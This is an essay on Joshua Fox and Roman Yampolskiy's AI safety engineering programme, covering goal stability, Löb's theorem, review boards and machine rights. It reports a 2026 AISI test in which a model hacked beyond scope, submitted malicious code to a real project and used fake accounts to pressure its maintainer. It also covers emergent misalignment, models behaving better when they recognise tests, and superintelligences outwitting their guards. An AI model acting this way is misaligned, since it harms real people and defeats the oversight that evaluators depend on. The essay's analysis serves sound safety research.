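So far the debate has been about which minds are possible, but nobody builds an AI by picking a goal at random. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then train it to be helpful. Fox's reasoning was about minds without human-like qualities, and a critic could fairly say that today's AI is more human-like than that.

Some of the evidence supports this critic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models often refused to help with the research, but refusals are easy to notice. The result is reassuring about these models on these tasks, though testers can only count the sabotage they can detect.

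Other work suggests that good conduct can be fragile. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Sometimes a narrow set of examples makes the model behave badly in areas the examples did not touch, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the damage is broad but uneven. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning to see whether a model could learn the examples equally well and behave better elsewhere, but found no strong case of this. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which test questions it would later answer badly.

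If a model's good conduct came from its intelligence, narrow training should not spoil it unless the model also became much less intelligent. To settle this, researchers would have to measure both ability and conduct. The finding could also count against Fox, because if bad conduct can spread from a few examples, good conduct may too, and training a machine to be benevolent might be easier than he feared.

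The most striking case occurred in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

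AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. They found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

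This looks very much like the clever psychopath. A more innocent explanation is that the model was mistaken about the facts. If it believed its targets were simulated, it may have seen nothing wrong with attacking them. That belief would have been correct in the replays but wrong in July, when the targets were real. Such a mistake also does not easily explain why the model kept attacking after the researchers told it that the target was a real person, unless it did not believe them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

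The case is decent evidence that a trained model can have moral knowledge and fail to act on it. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. AISI tested under deliberately permissive conditions, on a task that called for hacking, and Mythos 5 stayed within the limits in 34 of the 43 runs. A believer in value convergence can also reply that the model is not yet intelligent enough for its values to converge.

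That believer might be encouraged that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays. But those models also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved well only because they recognized the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In an earlier assessment of other incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning was declining across its production models and suspected that changes to its training were the reason.

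If changes in training made the newer models behave better, then people improved them on purpose, and the improvement is not evidence that intelligence alone brings benevolence. Finding such evidence would require making a model more capable without further training in good conduct, then checking whether it behaved better when nothing indicated that it was being tested.

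## What did Fox propose instead of trusting machines to become good?

Fox wanted engineers to give machines good goals on purpose and, if possible, to prove that the machines would keep them. He and Yampolskiy described this programme in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, published online in 2012 and in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2013. They complained that most work on machine ethics did little more than argue about which human school of ethics to install, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish. They proposed a new branch of engineering called AI safety engineering.

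### Why not just give it rules?

The best-known rules for machines come from a 1942 story by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. His robots must not injure a human or let one come to harm. They must obey human orders unless doing so would break the first rule, and must protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the first two.

Yampolskiy and Fox point out that laws which fail make for a good plot, so Asimov's stories are a poor guide to what real machines would do. They object more generally that no list of rules covers every situation, and that a machine cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could find its way round them. For example, a company that hates paying tax can obey the tax code to the letter and still pay very little if its accountants are cleverer than the legislators. It would not look for loopholes if it wanted the state to have the money.

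Fox and Yampolskiy also would not be satisfied with a machine that could predict people's moral judgments. A clever psychopath can do that, and people get moral questions wrong even by their own standards. They cite Fox's October 2011 lecture in Jerusalem, *Morality and Super-Optimizers*, for the claim that people should not want machines to behave as humans do. Their example is that humans want to stay alive for its own sake, which would be a dangerous terminal value in a machine much stronger than humans.

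They would also rather have a machine that is stable and safe by design, preferably with a mathematical proof, than one that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain conclusions. This fits awkwardly with their view that its goals must cover the whole range of human values, which they call complex and inconsistent. For example, a machine that has to weigh a patient's freedom against her health will need to deliberate.

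As for locking the machine away from the outside world, they consider this a stopgap at best, because a superintelligence could outwit its guards.

### Goals that survive every upgrade

Yampolskiy and Fox set the new field the "grand challenge" of giving machines a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Once a machine is as good as human engineers at designing the next machine, it can improve itself repeatedly without their help. Yampolskiy and Fox argue that the machine "must want to cooperate" from the beginning, and that the safety mechanism cannot be a constraint on what the machine does.

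Suppose, for illustration, that each upgrade has a 99.9% chance of leaving the machine's goals intact, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 upgrades is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that they survive 5,000 is below 1%. For a 99% chance of surviving 5,000 upgrades, the failure rate could be no higher than about one in 500,000 upgrades. It would be hard to establish a rate that low through ordinary testing, which helps explain why Yampolskiy and Fox wanted proofs. Ideally, each generation would prove that it and its next upgrade were safe, and outsiders would check the proof.

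They feared that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, might make such proofs impossible. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. It says that a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P itself. Take P to be 0 = 1. If the system could prove that any proof it had of 0 = 1 would be correct, it could also prove 0 = 1, and would be useless. Such a system, if consistent, therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

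Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering an upgrade that would follow the same policy with the same axioms. It cannot check all the upgrade's future actions, because the upgrade is meant to think of better ones. It could argue that the upgrade will act only on a proof of safety, so its actions will be safe. But that argument requires the machine to trust every proof in its own system, and Löb's theorem prevents it from justifying that trust. It could trust an upgrade with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

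MIRI kept working on this problem. It lists a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on "the Löbian Obstacle" and a 2015 introduction by LaVictoire to the role of Löb's theorem in its research.

The theorem does not rule out every useful proof. A machine might still prove particular facts about its successor, or accept very strong evidence instead of certainty, as people do when they drive over a bridge. Yampolskiy and Fox say only that the theorem "may" make the safety proofs impossible. They mention sceptics who expect complex systems to contain too many errors for any such guarantee, and they accept that a single bug, or even a short circuit, could undo one. They expect the machine itself to try to preserve its goals, which would help only if its designers got the goals right.

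Today's language models present a more basic difficulty. Proving that a machine will keep its goal requires an exact statement of that goal, and developers do not write one into a language model. They train the model until it behaves well enough, then have to work out what it has learned.

### Who should be allowed to try?

Yampolskiy and Fox call it unethical to do AGI research without careful safety design in advance. They see human extinction as the main danger. They add that a machine modelled on the human mind might be able to suffer, and that many experiments on it would then be wrong for the same reason that cruel experiments on people are wrong.

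Yampolskiy and Fox propose review boards like those that have overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s. AI experts trained in the ethical questions would read each research proposal and decide whether the work was narrow, such as software for sorting mail, or might lead to AGI. If it might, the board could supervise it, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely. They would encourage research on safety, as long as its risks were proportionate to its benefits.

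Yampolskiy and Fox cite as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up rules for combining DNA from different species and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. They say that scientists have largely kept to the rules, although a lab could get ahead by breaking them. This is encouraging, but biologists generally know whether they are cloning a pathogen, and it is much harder to know in advance whether a program will turn out to be general. Yampolskiy and Fox also give spellchecking as an example of harmless narrow AI. Language models start out by learning to predict the next piece of a text, which in 2012 would have looked much like spellchecking, and a review board might well have approved them.

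Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a board that could refuse permission before research began. Outside testing, such as AISI's work on Claude Mythos 5, also lets people other than the developers examine an AI, but AISI tested a model that already existed.

In 2025, MIRI published *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An agreement between states could cover companies that would never send a proposal to a university board, but it would be much harder to set up, since rival governments would have to sign it and then find ways to check on one another.

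### Machines as tools

Yampolskiy and Fox think people should build intelligent machines as tools, however powerful the machines become. Humans already depend heavily on modern farming and public-health systems, but few people fear these systems, because they exist to serve human ends. Yampolskiy and Fox expect the same of a superintelligence with the right goals. They argue that it would even protect human freedom, since humans value freedom. If its goals were wrong, they expect it to wipe humans out rather than enslave them, because it would have little use for slaves.

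Unlike a combine harvester, Yampolskiy and Fox's machine has to want to cooperate, which makes it more like a perfectly devoted servant. A servant who could suffer or who longed to be free would have a claim to rights, so they propose not building machines like that. They say that intelligent machines should not feel pain or desire freedom and social status, and that machines without such traits should not have human rights. They allow exceptions if a machine does have the characteristics that give humans moral standing.

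Part of their concern is political. Software is easy to copy, so a program with a vote could become a million voters before an election. They would also avoid making machines look very human, because people might then press for rights the machines had no basis for claiming.

Hanson was confident that people would sympathise with human-like machines. Econlib (2017) quotes his offer to bet $10,000, at even odds, that people in a survey would see robot characters like those in the television series *Westworld* as creatures to avoid hurting. The blogger who quoted him declined because he thought kind survey answers predict little about behaviour. He preferred to bet that no country with more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job.

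How to treat machines is now a practical question. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people will campaign for its rights and welfare.

Yampolskiy and Fox advise against making machines look very human because of much the same worry. But advice about what to build cannot settle whether an existing model can suffer. If Anthropic's uncertainty is reasonable, developers may already have built the kind of machine that Yampolskiy and Fox hoped to avoid. That machine might deserve moral consideration under their own principle.

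Fox also wrote about machines and values for *H+ Magazine*, which covers transhumanism, the movement to improve human abilities through technology. He says one of his 2011 articles there is about whether "cold, unfeeling" AIs can help people fulfil their deepest values. The idea of machines as tools implies that they can. A mobile phone has no feelings about friendship, but in *Human, More Human !* (2011) Fox says phones ended the misery of walking round the block wondering whether you and a friend had agreed on the right time and place.

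Fox mainly argues in that essay that technology should increase people's abilities without changing the preferences they would want to keep on reflection. He doesn't want anything to take away his compassion and turn him into a psychopathic killer, and Gandhi refuses the pill for much the same reason. But he would let technology remove an appetite for sugar that leads to diabetes. A machine that served humans would therefore have to identify which of their desires they would keep, and people disagree about this even within their own families.

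### Cooperation without enforcement

Fox's argument against relying on law and trade is about agents that cooperate because of what others might later do to them or for them. He also wrote about acausal trade, a kind of cooperation that needs no contact between the agents. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* credits "Fox, Joshua et al." with a LessWrong Wiki article on the subject from March 2012.

LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate or affect each other. The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each. But if each knows that the other reasons exactly as he does,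 they will make the same choice, and cooperating gets them 3 each instead of 1.

There is only a slim hope that this kind of reason would lead a superintelligence to treat humans well without police or courts. Each side would have to predict the other, and humans would be very bad at predicting a mind far beyond their own. The machine would also have to want something that humans could do for it.

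A commenter in *Gems from the Wiki Acausal Trade* wondered whether the idea was just ordinary decision theory, in which an agent models the parts of the universe it cannot observe and chooses whatever has the best expected result.

### Why humans are a poor guide to other minds

Yampolskiy and Fox's other joint paper, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*, is a chapter in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). It is about a mistake that engineers and philosophers can easily make. Humans are the only general intelligence we know, so people tend to assume that human features are features of intelligence itself, just as someone who had only seen birds fly might think that flying required feathers.

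In the chapter, Yampolskiy and Fox define a mind as anything good at achieving goals. They model it as a function that takes everything an agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action. There are infinitely many such functions, and no agent that a computer could run can learn to predict the behaviour of all the others. Some possible minds would therefore always baffle humans.

Many human traits come from human circumstances. People overvalue what they already own, so investors keep shares they should sell, but trading software does not have this problem. Each person has one body, whereas a program might control several or none. Evolution gave humans mostly self-centred goals, but a designer does not have to copy them. Yampolskiy and Fox think that machines may well have "a quite inhuman altruism", so they do not assume that an unfamiliar mind will be selfish.

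Yampolskiy and Fox offer evolution and markets as examples of powerful processes that achieve results without human-like minds. Evolution has no foresight, yet it produces living things that no engineer can match. Markets outperform central planners at their particular task without having any thoughts. The examples are good ones, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence because, as the two acknowledge, neither process is as flexible as a human mind.

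Unlike minds designed from scratch, minds copied from human brains would start with human values. Yampolskiy and Fox warn in their chapter that power far beyond any tyrant's might corrupt these copied minds. In their safety engineering paper, they say engineers must keep a copied mind's human values from going bad, while for a mind designed from scratch they must define good goals and then preserve them.

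Language models do not fit neatly into either category. Developers do not make them by scanning a brain, but the models pick up human knowledge and manners, and perhaps some human motives, from the writing they learn from. Developers are not starting from scratch, but they cannot assume that a model's values are human and only need protecting.

### The bet with Hanson

Fox's bet with Hanson is about whether copied or engineered minds will dominate first. Fox challenged Hanson to bet money while reviewing a draft of Hanson's book. They had agreed on the bet by July 2017, when Fox mentioned it in a comment on Econlib.

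According to Hanson, the bet is decided when non-biological minds of at least human ability directly control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computing power. If emulations of human brains control more of the machines' share than engineered AGI does, Fox owes Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in S&P 500-type funds at the time of the bet has become. If engineered AGI controls more, Hanson owes Fox that amount. The bet is void if the terms stop making sense, for example because nobody can tell whether a machine's intelligence is general.

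Hanson argues that complex systems are very hard to replace once they have adapted to one another in detail. People modify cities, languages and legal codes far more readily than they redesign them from scratch. The human mind is among the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has grown up around it, so he expects new minds to have an advantage if they can inherit most of the human mind's detail.

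Fox and Hanson agreed to judge doubtful cases on a scale, with an emulation of the cell connections in a particular brain at one end and general algorithms of the sort AI journals were then publishing at the other. Language models are clearly closer to the algorithms, so Fox would win if machines like them passed the test. But Hanson's reasoning has proved rather more accurate than his side of the bet. Developers did find it easier to inherit human detail than to reinvent it, though they got it from text instead of brains.

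Fox lists the bet but doesn't give a result. Hanson made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett. Barnett asked about it on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and 71 people collectively gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

### Has Fox changed his mind?

Long before language models appeared, Fox used his LessWrong account, Joshua_Fox, to ask Yudkowsky whether engineers could create a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and whether Yudkowsky had a feasible one himself. Fox also asked whether human morality was in some deep sense better than that of the Kzinti, fictional aliens who settle matters by duels to the death. Fox found their morality repugnant for humans but thought the Kzinti had a moral "right" to it. His engineering programme aims machines at what humans value, whether or not those values are better than anyone else's.

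More recently, Fox has taken up the argument that language models will become quite human if they get good enough at predicting what humans write. In comments that seem to date from 2023 or later (*All of JoshuaFox's Comments + Replies*), he asked for evidence against it. He wanted signs of a fundamentally different cognitive architecture, not examples of models being manipulative, silly or nasty, since people are like that too.

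Daniel Kokotajlo, another LessWrong user, replied that language models lack bodily senses, read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, and learn by a different rule. He expected that if researchers could directly compare how humans and language models think, the two would form separate groups. He may well be right, but two minds can work very differently and still want the same things. Fox's programme depends more on what a machine wants, and these differences are only indirect evidence of that.

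Fox seems to have kept his basic view. He was impressed enough by ChatGPT to wonder why nobody was giving it a proper Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. When he asked LessWrong users where to donate to reduce the risk from AGI, he was most interested in foundational and engineering research. Fox writes on his website that AGI, once developed, will put humanity at tremendous risk but could make people's lives much better "if done right".
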